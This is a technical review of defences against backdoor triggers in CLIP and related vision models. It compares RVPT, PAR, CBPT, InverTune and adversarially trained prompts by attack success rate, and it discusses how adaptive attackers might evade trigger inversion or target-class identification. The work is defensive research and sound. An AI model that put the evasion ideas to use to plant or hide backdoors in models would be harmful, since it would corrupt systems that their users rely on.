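Suppose the description "dog" has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and "banana" has (0, 1, 0). A photograph of a dog has features (1, 0, 0), and the trigger changes them to (1, 2, 0), so the model answers "banana". The resistivity to the trigger is the cosine similarity between the photograph's features with and without the trigger, which is 0.45.

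Now let the prompt add (0, 0, 10) to the features of every image. The clean dog's features become (1, 0, 10). Their cosine with the original features is only 0.10, so the repelling loss is low. The model still classifies the image as a dog, with near certainty at CLIP's usual temperature of about 0.01, so the clean loss is low too. The triggered dog's features become (1, 2, 10). The resistivity has risen to 0.98 because both vectors now consist mostly of the added constant, but the model still classifies the triggered image as a banana.

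Prompts are well suited to producing this solution because, in Petrov and colleagues' formula, a single prompt vector shrinks the old output of an attention head and adds a fixed vector to it. Determining whether RVPT removes a backdoor therefore requires measuring the ASR, not just the repelling loss or the resistivity.

### The result against BadCLIP

Zhang and colleagues tested RVPT on ImageNet against BadCLIP, which they describe as the most advanced multimodal attack. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.83% with no defence, 89.70% after CleanCLIP and 2.76% with RVPT. Clean accuracy with RVPT was 61.81%.

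Compared with the undefended model, RVPT reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by about 97 percentage points. In the published abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that RVPT reduces the ASR "from 89.70% to 2.76%", but 89.70% is the rate that remained after CleanCLIP.

BadCLIP++, by Liang and colleagues, gives some outside support for the CleanCLIP figure, reporting an ASR of 89.60% and a clean accuracy of 53.98% against the same attack. This may not be a separate measurement, because the two papers report identical results for contrastive fine-tuning (an ASR of 92.50% and a clean accuracy of 54.50%), which suggests that some of the numbers have a common source.

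Liang and colleagues' comparison also includes CleanerCLIP, another fine-tuning defence, which did far better than CleanCLIP. It reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 1.61%, with a clean accuracy of 52.95%. That ASR is similar to RVPT's or slightly lower. RVPT's accuracy is almost nine points higher, although part of that gap comes from training on labelled ImageNet images and then testing on ImageNet. CleanCLIP is therefore a weak baseline for this attack, and the gap between its ASR of 89.70% and RVPT's 2.76% exaggerates RVPT's lead over other defences.

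### Does resistivity explain the result?

The comparison with ordinary prompts shows that the repelling loss caused the improvement, because the rest of the set-up was the same. (The slides give an ASR of 96.66% for ordinary prompts instead of 98.14%, a difference too small to matter.)

It is harder to show that the loss worked by raising resistivity. In Zhang and colleagues' plots, resistivity rose and the attack success rate (ASR) fell, but the same change in training caused both. When the perturbation is the trigger itself, the two also measure nearly the same thing, because a trigger that hardly moves the features will usually not change the model's answer. Resistivity to *unrelated* perturbations is more informative, but the evidence there is a correlation across a handful of encoders.

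Low resistivity cannot be the whole cause. A clean CLIP presumably encodes just as much unnecessary detail, yet the BadNets patch reduced its accuracy by less than four points. Training on class labels doesn't protect a model from backdoors either, since Gu and colleagues planted theirs in ordinary supervised classifiers. Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that CLIP's vulnerabilities "primarily stem from" its encoding of extra features, but the evidence better supports the weaker claim that a trigger can act on these features and that a prompt can prevent this by suppressing them.

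One could test the explanation by training a model directly for stable features, without pushing them away from anything, and seeing whether the backdoor disappears. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this, but it changes CLIP's weights and uses no prompts. Lei Feng is an author of both papers.

To find out which perturbations expose a backdoor, they first took 256 ImageNet images and two backdoored encoders. One was backdoored with BadCLIP, whose trigger was a 16 × 16 patch in the bottom-right corner, and the other with BadVision, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. For each image they computed two perturbations, a faint one covering the whole picture and a 32 × 32 patch in the centre. They optimised both to move the features as far as possible from their clean values, without using any knowledge of the trigger or the target class, "mushroom".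 The table shows the rise in the probability of "mushroom" compared with a random perturbation of the same kind, and where that rise ranked among the 1,000 classes.

| Backdoor | Whole-image perturbation | Central patch |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision (whole-image trigger) | +30.61 points, 1st | +0.03 points, 218th |
| BadCLIP (patch trigger) | +0.11 points, 147th | +3.43 points, 1st |

The patch exposed BadCLIP's target even though it was in a different place from the real trigger and covered four times the area. A perturbation of the wrong shape exposed almost nothing. Resistivity is therefore hard to treat as a single property of a model, because a model can be stable under one kind of perturbation and highly vulnerable to another. An average over several kinds could easily hide that vulnerability.

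Wang and colleagues then trained the encoder to undo both perturbations. At each step they computed new perturbations, fine-tuned the weights to move the perturbed image's features back towards the clean image's, and used CLIP's normal contrastive loss to keep images matched to their captions. This brought the ASR below 1% for six attacks on two encoders. When they removed parts of the method, they found that the patch loss was critical against BadCLIP and the whole-image loss was critical against BadVision.

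These results are better evidence for a causal role than the resistivity plots, because they show that removing a particular sensitivity removes the matching backdoor. RVPT moves the features of clean images away from those the backdoored model produces, whereas Wang and colleagues treat clean features as a trustworthy reference and pull other features towards them. Both approaches defeat BadCLIP, so moving clean features away from their old values is not necessary in general, and may help RVPT mainly by making the features less sensitive. Confirming this would require the same experiment with prompts, since fine-tuning can remove sensitivities that a prompt cannot.

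*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares backdoored models with clean ones under a different kind of perturbation, small changes to weights. The models it studies pass an image encoder's output to a language model through a small connecting layer. Changing that layer's weights slightly raised the loss on clean data more in backdoored models than in clean ones. Backdoored models may therefore be unusually fragile in several ways, only some of which involve the image.

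RVPT's own gain in stability is selective too, since the prompted model still fails against adversarial perturbations.

### Pushing the whole model away

Singh and colleagues arrived at the idea of repulsion independently and applied it to CLIP's weights. Their starting point was a weakness in CleanCLIP.

CleanCLIP minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the contrastive loss on clean image-caption pairs. The second trains the model to give each image and a heavily distorted copy of it matching embeddings, and does the same for text. Because the second loss treats images and text separately, it is supposed to weaken the false link between the trigger and the target caption.

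Singh and colleagues argue that this works mainly when the distortions resemble the trigger. The usual BadNets and Blended triggers in CLIP experiments are random noise, and the distortions include noise. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 14.2% with a noise patch but 62.3% with a patch of coloured stripes one pixel wide. Giving the second loss more weight lowered clean accuracy and left the ASR about the same. Adding stripes to the distortions protected the model against a striped version of Blended, but it remained vulnerable to a trigger made of the word "Watermarked".

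Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), does without heavy distortions. For a batch of clean images, let S be the average squared distance between the embeddings of the model in training, φ, and those of the original poisoned model, φ_P:

S = average of ‖φ(x) − φ_P(x)‖² = 2 − 2 × average cosine similarity

PAR minimises the contrastive loss minus S, which measures how far the image embeddings have moved from those of the original model, with a similar term for the text encoder. Once S passes a threshold, its term drops out and training concentrates on recovering accuracy. This prevents the model from drifting further from its original embeddings than the defender intends. A threshold of 0.5, for example, would correspond to an average cosine similarity of 0.75 between the new and original embeddings.

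| Trigger | No defence: ASR (clean accuracy) | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% (57.5%) | 14.2% (53.0%) | 6.3% (53.3%) |
| Blended noise | 99.4% (57.7%) | 19.5% (53.4%) | 0.0% (53.6%) |
| "Watermarked" text | 95.6% (56.9%) | 42.4% (53.3%) | 18.1% (53.4%) |

The same principle therefore also removes much of a backdoor when the whole model is fine-tuned, captions replace class labels, and repulsion is applied only at the final embedding. PAR also adds mild noise and small cut-out patches during training, so repulsion may not account for all of the effect. Of these three triggers, PAR was least effective against the text watermark, which would be a useful addition to the six attacks on which Zhang and colleagues tested RVPT.

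### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

If RVPT works by discarding features that the training task does not need, it should do worse on images that are hard to classify without them. Zhang and colleagues trained the prompts on ImageNet and tested them on related datasets with a different mix of images. One was ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong. With the BadCLIP backdoor, RVPT reduced clean accuracy there from 30.80% to 16.84%. The ASR with RVPT was 12.84%, more than four times its value on ImageNet.

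On ImageNet, the same defence had not reduced accuracy compared with the undefended model, so a defender who tests the prompted model only on images like the training set would miss the drop. Some of the drop may come from ordinary overfitting, which could affect any prompt trained on 16 images per class, rather than from the repelling loss. But a drop would also follow from the rationale for RVPT, which is that CLIP's wide range of features is a liability, because CLIP probably relies on those features to handle unusual images.

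RVPT makes the model narrower, which a hospital with one scanner and a fixed list of diagnoses can accept, provided its images stay the same. The method is less suitable for someone who wants CLIP to handle unanticipated images, because it removes part of that ability.

### Prompting or repairing the weights

RVPT needs far less time and data than CleanCLIP, but its advantage over newer methods is smaller. Wang and colleagues used 20,000 ImageNet samples, compared with RVPT's 16,000. Singh and colleagues found that PAR works even with computer-generated images and captions, so a defender doesn't need to collect real ones.

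Repairing the weights also leaves no separate prompt that a later user might forget to load, and the repaired CLIP runs at its original speed. RVPT makes the most sense when a defender has only a small labelled dataset or wants to keep one frozen copy of CLIP for several tasks.

### How far others have tested it

Three later comparisons of CLIP defences did not include RVPT. Wang and colleagues compared their method with plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune, a defence that reconstructs the trigger. Liang and colleagues reported results for fine-tuning defences. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) evaluated CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP, PAR and a defence called ABD. The 2.76% against BadCLIP therefore still comes only from Zhang and colleagues' own experiments.

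Defences of this type can look much weaker when other researchers test them, which is a reason to want an outside test. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, PAR cut the ASR of the noise triggers to 6.3% and 0.0%. In the third comparison, on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, PAR left an average ASR of 35.65% across four older attacks, including BadNets and Blended. CleanerCLIP, which had almost eliminated BadCLIP in Liang and colleagues' table, left 24.19%. However, the models, triggers and training settings differ between the papers, and people who propose a new defence have little incentive to tune the old ones.

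Zhang and colleagues also report no tests of RVPT against an attack designed to survive it. All six attacks they used predate the defence, so the attackers had no reason to hide the trigger among features that the clean loss protects or in units that clean images never activate.

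## Prompts trained against a reconstructed trigger

RVPT makes up for the missing training signal by assuming which features a trigger uses. A defender can instead reconstruct something like the trigger from the suspect model, add it to clean images and train the prompt on those images with their correct labels. In the threshold example, one such image would push the prompt in the right direction if the reconstructed trigger activates the same unit as the real one.

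### Searching for a trigger

The search for such a stand-in, trigger inversion, goes back to Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They reasoned from what a trigger has to do. It must turn an image of any class into the target class, and it must be small enough to go unnoticed. Let d(k) be the size of the smallest change that sends every image to class k. If the model has a backdoor with target class c and a trigger of size |t|, then

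d(c) ≤ |t| ≪ d(k) for every other class k

The defender does not know c, so the search covers every class in turn. Each candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class, gradient descent adjusts the mask m and pattern Δ until the model assigns the altered images to that class, with a penalty that keeps the mask small. An outlier test then identifies any class whose mask is much smaller than the rest. That class is the suspected target, and its mask and pattern form a working copy of the trigger. Wang and colleagues used the copy to filter incoming images, prune neurons and retrain the model. The method needs the model's weights, some correctly labelled images and a model in which most classes have no backdoor.

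This recipe suits CLIP badly because CLIP has no fixed list of classes to search, and because the recipe measures a trigger's size by how many pixels it changes, whereas Blended changes every pixel slightly. *CLIP-Inspector*, which uses inversion mainly to flag tampered prompts, points out that a penalty on the mask drives a few pixels to extreme values and so cannot reproduce a faint trigger that covers the whole image. Its search lets every pixel change, but by no more than 4/255 of the full range. It raises the image's similarity to the suspected class relative to the most similar other class, so that the remaining classes don't dilute the gradient.

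### Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning

Kong and colleagues (2025) combined inversion with prompt learning in Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), a defence for CLIP. It keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and works in three steps.

1. The defender guesses the likely target class, c.
2. The defender optimises a perturbation δ with a contrastive loss, which pulls the perturbed image's embedding towards a "positive" example and away from negative ones. The result is the stand-in trigger.
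3. The defender trains a separate text prompt for each class, using the stand-in.

This is a *bi-level* problem, because the outer optimisation depends on the solution of an inner one:

P* = argmin over P of L_out(P, δ*), where δ* = argmin over δ of L_con(δ, c)

P is the set of class-wise text prompts, and L_con is the contrastive loss. L_out is the sum of three losses, which together keep clean images in their own classes and return triggered images to their original classes.

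On CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, CBPT reduced the mean ASR across seven attacks from 85.17% to 0.39%, with clean accuracy near 58.9%. Given that mean, no single attack could have an ASR above about 2.7%.

The result depends heavily on the inner search. BadCLIP's ASR was 24.71% when Kong and colleagues used the closest image as the positive example, and 0.54% when they used the farthest. This is probably because an ordinary small change can move an image towards a close neighbour, while reaching a distant one requires the backdoor's shortcut. Prompt length also matters, because longer prompts reduced clean accuracy.

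Kong and colleagues compared CBPT with only two other defences, and their main experiments did not include an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew the method could target the guess in step 1 or the search in step 2.

### What a text prompt can and cannot repair

CBPT learns text prompts, so it moves the boundaries between classes without changing any image's features. In the earlier example, "dog" has the embedding (1, 0, 0), "banana" has (0, 1, 0), and a dog with the trigger has features (1, 2, 0). The triggered dog's cosine similarity is 0.45 with "dog" and 0.89 with "banana". If training moves the "banana" embedding to (−1, 1, 0), the triggered dog's similarity with "banana" drops to 0.32 and the model classifies the image as "dog". A real banana with features (0, 1, 0) still matches the new "banana" embedding, with a similarity of 0.71.

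This works because the triggered image's features still partly represent a dog. If the trigger sent every image to exactly (0, 1, 0), no text prompt could distinguish a triggered dog from a banana. Repairing the descriptions also does not help software that uses the image features directly. A captioning model such as LLaVA, attached to the same image encoder, would still receive the corrupted features.

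Measurements in *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) help to explain why text prompts can succeed against real attacks. With BadCLIP and two older attacks, on two encoders, triggered images formed their own cluster, and their nearest neighbour was almost never a photograph of the target class (0.10% of cases at most). For BadCLIP, the paper also compares triggered images from ten classes with the ten class descriptions. The target description always scored highest, but the true description came second for seven of the nine non-target classes. A prompt that lowers the target description's score would therefore often restore the correct answer, although the second-highest description would presumably be wrong more often with 1,000 classes.

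The separate cluster also counts against the idea that BadCLIP survives a linear probe because its triggered images lie among photographs of the target class. The triggered images may only need to fall on that class's side of the output layer's boundary.

### InverTune: the same idea applied to weights

InverTune also reconstructs a trigger, but then changes CLIP's weights. To find the target class without searching every class separately, it computes a *universal adversarial perturbation*, a single change applied to every image that makes the model misclassify as many as possible, into any wrong class. The suspected target is the class whose share of the predictions rises most when the perturbation is applied.

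On a clean CLIP model, the most common wrong class varied from run to run. On a model with the BadCLIP backdoor, the perturbation raised the number of predictions of "mushroom", the backdoor's target class, from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000.

Sun and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. They assume that the trigger adds roughly the same vector to every image's embedding, that this vector points towards the target description, and that moving along it raises the score of any wrong class with the smallest change. Under these assumptions, a search for a universal perturbation ends up at the target class. The theorem adds little, since the assumptions come close to stating its conclusion.

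The theorem also describes the perturbation as "functionally equivalent" to the trigger, which is too strong. The two lead to the same predicted class, but their features lie far apart, which matters for repair. When Sun and colleagues repaired the BadCLIP model with the universal perturbation instead of a reconstructed trigger, the ASR was still 54.33%. It was 33.42% with adversarial examples aimed at "mushroom" and 0.49% with the reconstructed trigger.

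The method reconstructs the trigger with a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, but uses four losses. One moves the altered image closer to the target description and further from the others. The other three limit the change in the image's embedding, the visible change and the size of the mask. The repair then compares the model's activations on clean and altered images, finds the neurons whose activations differ most in the most affected layers, and fine-tunes only those. One loss trains these neurons to respond to altered images as they do to clean ones, and a second keeps image-text similarities for clean images close to their original values. The final stage needs only 64 images and 200 steps, but the whole procedure uses 50,000 images and takes about two hours on one graphics card.

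The table shows each stage for a CLIP ResNet-50. SIG adds faint stripes to the image. BadEncoder plants a backdoor in the image encoder alone and uses a white patch as the trigger.

| Attack | Rise in "mushroom" predictions | Next largest rise | ASR of reconstructed trigger | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 39.93 points | 23.28 (echidna) | 83.73% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 61.06 points | 4.76 (doormat) | 90.21% | 0.14% |
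| SIG | 37.40 points | 17.59 (agaric) | 76.38% | 0.28% |
| WaNet | 26.38 points | 25.99 (agaric) | 90.81% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 4.20 points | 0.58 (pillow) | 75.58% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 97.23 points | 2.13 (agaric) | 89.72% | 0.49% |

Clean accuracy after the repair averaged 54.96%. With BadCLIP, it fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. CBPT's accuracy was higher, at about 58.9% on the same type of encoder, but the two figures come from separate experiments. On ViT-B/32, the encoder that Zhang and colleagues used for RVPT, InverTune reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 99.23% to 0.17% and clean accuracy from 60.97% to 54.83%.

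Sun and colleagues cite RVPT as a method that needs precise tuning, but they do not test it. They tested CleanerCLIP on ViT-B/32, where BadCLIP still had an ASR of 64.60%. Liang and colleagues had reported 1.61% for the same defence and attack, so these comparisons depend a lot on the set-up.

### Attacks on the inversion step

Unlike Kong and colleagues, Sun and colleagues tested attackers who know the whole defence. One attacker optimised the trigger both to work well and to resist reconstruction. InverTune still reconstructed a trigger with an ASR of 95.77%, and the repair reduced the attack's own ASR from 98.58% to 0.13%. The other attacker optimised the trigger only to resist reconstruction and relied on later fine-tuning to make the backdoor effective. The reconstructed trigger then reached an ASR of only 63.51%, but the repair still reduced the attack's ASR to 0.01%. An imperfect copy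 of the trigger can therefore be enough to remove the backdoor, at least when the defender can change the model's weights.

Both attackers tried to spoil the reconstruction, and in both cases InverTune identified the target class correctly. The identification step looks like the weaker point. Sun and colleagues ran the rest of the defence with the wrong class on purpose, using the BadCLIP model whose target was "mushroom":

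| Class given to the defence | BadCLIP's ASR afterwards |
|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 0.49% |
| Agaric (a kind of mushroom) | 0.97% |
| Maillot | 49.38% |
| Cardigan | 57.56% |
| Bee | 78.88% |

Guessing a class close in meaning to the real target does little harm, which matters for WaNet because mushroom beat agaric by only 192 images out of 50,000. A more distant guess leaves much of the backdoor in place. An attacker could try to cause one by making an unrelated class even easier to reach than the real target, but neither adaptive attack tried this. The target may also be missing from the defender's list of candidate classes. Sun and colleagues search the 1,000 ImageNet classes and argue that one of them will usually be close enough in meaning, but an attacker could choose a target for which that is false.

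Weak backdoors can also escape identification. With only about 50 poisoned examples, InverTune failed to find the target, although the attack succeeded only 1.30% of the time. At five times that poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 65.53% of the time before the defence and 0.05% after it.

A model with several backdoors can need more than one round. With two targets, mushroom and lemon, a single round reduced the ASRs to 0.62% and 2.20%. The trigger reconstructed for "mushroom" also put "lemon" among the top three answers 77.90% of the time, so the two backdoors evidently shared part of their mechanism. With four targets, three still had ASRs of 20% to 24% after one round. A second round left all four below 2.4%, with clean accuracy down from 58.40% to 54.81%. A defender who expects only one backdoor might stop too early.

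### Triggers that are not patterns

A trigger reconstructed as a mask and a pattern adds the same content to every image, so it cannot exactly reproduce WaNet's warp or ISSBA's image-specific noise. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei et al.) reports that inversion methods built around fixed input patterns fail to detect models whose trigger is a change of style.

An earlier version of *InverTune* (2025) states that its masks and patterns can reconstruct even global transformations. The WaNet result supports a weaker claim, because the search produced an irregular pattern rather than a warp, though that pattern activated the backdoor 90.81% of the time. For training, the stand-in only has to have the same effect as the trigger, not look like it. Sun and colleagues do not mention WaNet's noise mode when they describe their attack. If training had included this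 mode, which teaches the model to ignore pixel-level artefacts, a pasted pattern might be a much poorer substitute.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, avoid the difficulty by not reconstructing an input at all. They look for the trigger's effect on the features just before a classifier's final linear layer. If image i has features hᵢ, and w_k holds the final layer's weights for class k, they find the shortest vector s that moves every image into class k:

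minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

The classes' constant terms are left out. This is a convex problem with a single best solution, so the search cannot get stuck on a poor one. The class with an unusually short vector is the suspected target. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a WaNet backdoor, the target's vector was 2.91 standard deviations shorter than average, while the next shortest was 0.14 standard deviations shorter. The method also found the target of IAB, an attack whose trigger depends on the image.

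Iwahana and colleagues then add s to the features of clean images and fine-tune the weights to restore the correct labels. This reduced the ASR to 0.52% for WaNet and 0.38% for IAB, with clean accuracy above 92%. The plain BadNets patch was harder to remove, with an ASR of 10.88% after fine-tuning. The threshold for calling a vector unusually short also has to be chosen carefully. They used −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and −3.5 for a 200-class dataset, on which even a clean model produced a vector at −2.45.

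This kind of inversion would suit text prompts better than visual ones. The defence adds s after the image encoder, so a visual prompt cannot learn to stop the trigger from producing s. Training could only teach the prompt to move clean features further from the class boundaries. A text prompt changes the boundaries themselves, much as fine-tuning the final layer does. To teach a visual prompt to block a trigger, the defender needs a stand-in for it that enters the encoder with the image.

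### A visual version

CBPT trains text prompts and InverTune changes weights. The formulation below, which trains a visual prompt against a stand-in trigger, is a proposal and not a published defence:

min over p of { L_clean(p) + β · max over δ in S of [average of −log P(y | x + δ, p)] }

p is a pixel prompt or a set of token prompts, S is the set of stand-in triggers the search may use, and β is the weight on the second loss. Training would alternate between two steps. The defender first updates δ with the prompt fixed, to cause as many errors as possible across a batch of images, and then updates the prompt with δ fixed, to restore the correct labels. The model's weights stay frozen. The same δ must apply to every image in the batch, because a separate δ for each image would turn the task into defence against ordinary adversarial perturbations.

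The threshold example shows why the choice of S matters. The real trigger raises a unit's input from 0 to 3, and the unit switches on above 1. If S only allows stand-ins that raise the input to 2, training lowers the prompt's contribution c until 2 + c = 1, so c = −1. The stand-ins then no longer switch the unit on, and searching S again finds nothing more to correct. But the real trigger still gives the unit an input of 2 and switches it on. InverTune could work with a weak copy of the trigger because it changed the neurons themselves, but a prompt that only offsets the trigger may need a copy at least as strong as the original. A larger S also has a drawback, since the prompt must then resist many changes that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

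It is less clear whether the inner search should aim at a suspected target class. The formula above maximises errors of any kind, and a universal perturbation found that way was a poor basis for repair in Sun and colleagues' InverTune experiments. But *GARD* succeeded with untargeted perturbations. It computed new ones at every training step, whereas the comparison in those experiments reused one from InverTune's first stage. This suggests that repeating the search may matter more than knowing the target, though the two methods differ in other ways and both change model weights rather than a prompt. A targeted version of the proposal would choose δ to maximise the probability of the suspected class c, so it would depend on guessing c correctly.

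The prompt must also be added at the right layers. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, Sun and colleagues found that BadCLIP's reconstructed trigger changed activations most, relative to their clean values, in the fourth and fifth of the twelve layers. RVPT's prompts start at the fourth layer, so they are just early enough to act on both. Prompts placed only in the last few layers would have to undo the trigger's effect after it had spread through the image's tokens.

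Before building the full method, a researcher could run a simpler experiment that keeps RVPT's frozen model, prompt design and 16 images per class, but trains the prompt on correctly labelled images carrying the real BadCLIP trigger. No defender could do this in practice, but it would show how well the prompt can work when the trigger is reconstructed perfectly. If the ASR stayed high, better inversion would be unlikely to help, and the defender would need a more flexible prompt or access to the weights. If the ASR fell close to zero without a large loss of clean accuracy, the remaining problem would be to reconstruct the trigger accurately enough.

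## Whether robustness to adversarial perturbations carries over to triggers

The visual defence proposed above searches for one change δ that fools the model on a whole batch of images. If it searched for a separate δ for each image instead, it would be *adversarial training*, the standard way to make a model resist adversarial perturbations. Researchers have trained prompts in this way since 2022. If the resulting robustness also protected against triggers, a defender could use their methods unchanged.

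### Two different threats

Adversarial training of a prompt p solves

min over p of { average over (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log P(y | x + δ, p)] }

while the model's weights stay frozen. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, usually between 1/255 and 8/255 of the full range. The inner search normally uses *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and trims any change over the limit after each one. The defender then updates p to lower the loss on the resulting images. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after such an attack.

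An adversarial attacker leaves the model unchanged but must compute a new, small perturbation for each image. A backdoor attacker plants the backdoor once, during training, and can then reuse a trigger of any size. Zhang and colleagues used a BadNets patch 16 pixels wide, which can turn a black pixel white. They gave the Blended trigger a weight of 0.2, which can change a pixel by up to 51/255. A warp can also change pixel values a lot wherever it moves an edge.

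A trigger that changes no pixel by more than ε is one of the perturbations allowed in the inner search, so a model that withstands every allowed perturbation of an image also withstands the trigger on that image. A true robust accuracy of 50% would therefore guarantee a poisoned accuracy of at least 50%. This guarantee does not extend to triggers that change any pixel by more than ε.

In practice the guarantee can fail even for faint triggers, because PGD may not find the worst perturbation. The gradient gives no information about a trigger unit that is off on clean images, like the one in the threshold example. PGD also has easier ways to cause errors than activating a backdoor. Adversarial perturbations at ε = 1/255 make undefended CLIP misclassify almost every image even when it has no backdoor, so training may rarely produce a perturbation that activates one.

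### One border or ten

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, trained pixel prompts for a ResNet-18 that classified 94.92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A ten-step attack at ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero, with or without an ordinary border prompt. A single adversarially trained border raised robust accuracy to 16.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 27.75%. They argue that this is because one fixed pattern lacks the capacity to counter perturbations that differ from image to image.

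They therefore trained a separate border for each class, a method they call Class-wise Adversarial Visual Prompting (C-AVP). The true class of a test image is unknown, so the defender tries all ten borders. If vᵢ is the border for class i and fᵢ is the model's score for that class, the prediction is the class with the highest

fᵢ(x + vᵢ)

Training each border only on images of its own class performed worse, with 19.69% clean and 13.91% robust accuracy. A border trained only on cats can succeed by making the model label every image "cat". Chen and colleagues point out that the border then acts as a backdoor trigger on a photograph of a dog, with "cat" as the target class.

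The final method trains the borders together and adds three penalties. For a photograph of a dog, they require that:

- the dog border gives "dog" a higher score than any other border gives its own class;
- the cat border does not make "cat" score higher than "dog", and likewise for the other classes;
- "dog" scores higher with the dog border than with any other.

This raised clean accuracy to 57.57% and robust accuracy to 34.75%, about twice the single border's figures. The second penalty, which directly opposes the trigger-like effect, helped most, giving 40.01% clean accuracy and 25.40% robust accuracy on its own.

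C-AVP took 1.4 times as long per image as the undefended model. The fastest of three other test-time defences took 59 times as long, but reached a robust accuracy of 50.6% with similar clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe their test images as adversarial examples against the base model. An attacker who also targeted the ten borders and the selection rule could probably reduce C-AVP's robust accuracy further.

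The selection rule would be a particular weakness on a backdoored model, because a trigger raises the target class's score and the rule picks the class with the highest score. Chen and colleagues tested only a normally trained network, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Attacks that ignore the prompt

Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) found in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* that an attack computed without the prompt can give a badly misleading result. They first combined token prompts with ordinary adversarial training, which computed its perturbations on the frozen model alone. Their method, ADAPT, computes them with the prompts in place. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

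| What the defender trains | Clean | PGD on the frozen model | PGD through the prompts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, ordinary adversarial training | 94.84% | 90.30% | 3.04% | 1.70% |
| Prompts, ADAPT | 79.05% | not reported | 38.27% | 19.90% |
| Whole model, adversarial training | 82.42% | no prompts | 53.41% (no prompts) | 34.77% |

The apparent robustness of 90.30% was almost entirely an artefact. A single-step attack did more damage than a ten-step one, reducing accuracy to 82.49%. Ten steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the gradients must have been pointing in the wrong direction. An attack that uses no gradients confirmed this by reducing accuracy to 5.06%.

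ADAPT trains the output layer and the layer that turns image patches into tokens as well as the prompts, so it is not purely a prompt method. With the patch layer frozen, its clean accuracy was 67.45% and its robust accuracy was 26.75%. Even the full method trains only 820,000 parameters, compared with 86 million for the whole model, but it falls well short of full adversarial training.

The position of the prompts also mattered. Eskandar and colleagues divided 96 prompt tokens among different numbers of layers. With all 96 at the first layer, clean accuracy was 27.33% and robust accuracy was 18.34%. With 12 in each of the first eight layers, they were 41.14% and 25.68%, although the number of trained values was the same. This agrees with the earlier point that prompts at several layers can change attention in ways that a prompt at one layer cannot.

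### Tuning a prompt for each test image

Much recent work on CLIP adapts a text prompt to each image as it arrives. The defender makes several altered copies of the image, called *views*, adjusts the prompt using CLIP's predictions for them, and combines the predictions. This requires no labels or training set.

*SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) uses 15 views and scores each one by how stable its prediction is under small further changes and how close its features are to those of the other views. One gradient step then adjusts four text-prompt vectors, making the three most confident predictions more certain and bringing them closer to those of the high-scoring views. The final answer is a score-weighted average over all the views and the original image.

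The table gives average accuracies on ten datasets for CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder under a seven-step attack at ε = 1/255. R-TPT, an earlier method by Sheng and colleagues (2025), makes predictions more confident but does not require the views to agree. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026), which uses attention to guide test-time tuning, also treats R-TPT as the state of the art.

| Method | Tunes a prompt | Clean | Robust |
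|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 55.8% | 0.8% |
| Plain average over views | No | 53.2% | 34.2% |
| R-TPT | Yes | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| SS-TPT | Yes | 55.1% | 46.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the views rather than the prompt. The attacker optimises the perturbation for the original image, so the perturbation loses much of its effect when the defender alters that image. Even within SS-TPT, the weighted average matters more than the new training loss, which brings predictions into agreement. Robust accuracy was still 45.5% with the weights but without that loss.

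These attacks did not account for the defence. Kim and Um also ran an adaptive attack through the whole procedure, which lowered robust accuracy from 81.0% to 69.3% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and from 34.6% to 22.1% on DTD, a set of textures. Much of the robustness therefore remains under an adaptive attack, at least at this small budget.

The same procedure could go wrong on a backdoored model. Cropping may remove a patch in the corner, but a Blended trigger covers the whole image and would remain in most views. The model would tend to assign those views to the target class, and they would tend to lie close together, since triggered images form their own cluster. They would therefore get high scores, and the tuning would make the model more confident in the target class. Kim and Um acknowledge that corrupted views which agree with one another could mislead their method,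 but call this rare. It might be the usual case on backdoored models, which they did not test.

### Robustness inherited from the base model

A defender can also start from a model that is already robust. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, took networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet and adapted them to new tasks by learning ordinary pixel prompts. These networks kept some of their robustness, whereas normally trained networks with prompts had none.

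They also inherited the low clean accuracy that often comes with adversarial training. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a label mapping updated during training, clean accuracy on traffic signs was 17.64%, compared with 53.94% for a normally trained network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 11.51% and 38.87%, respectively.

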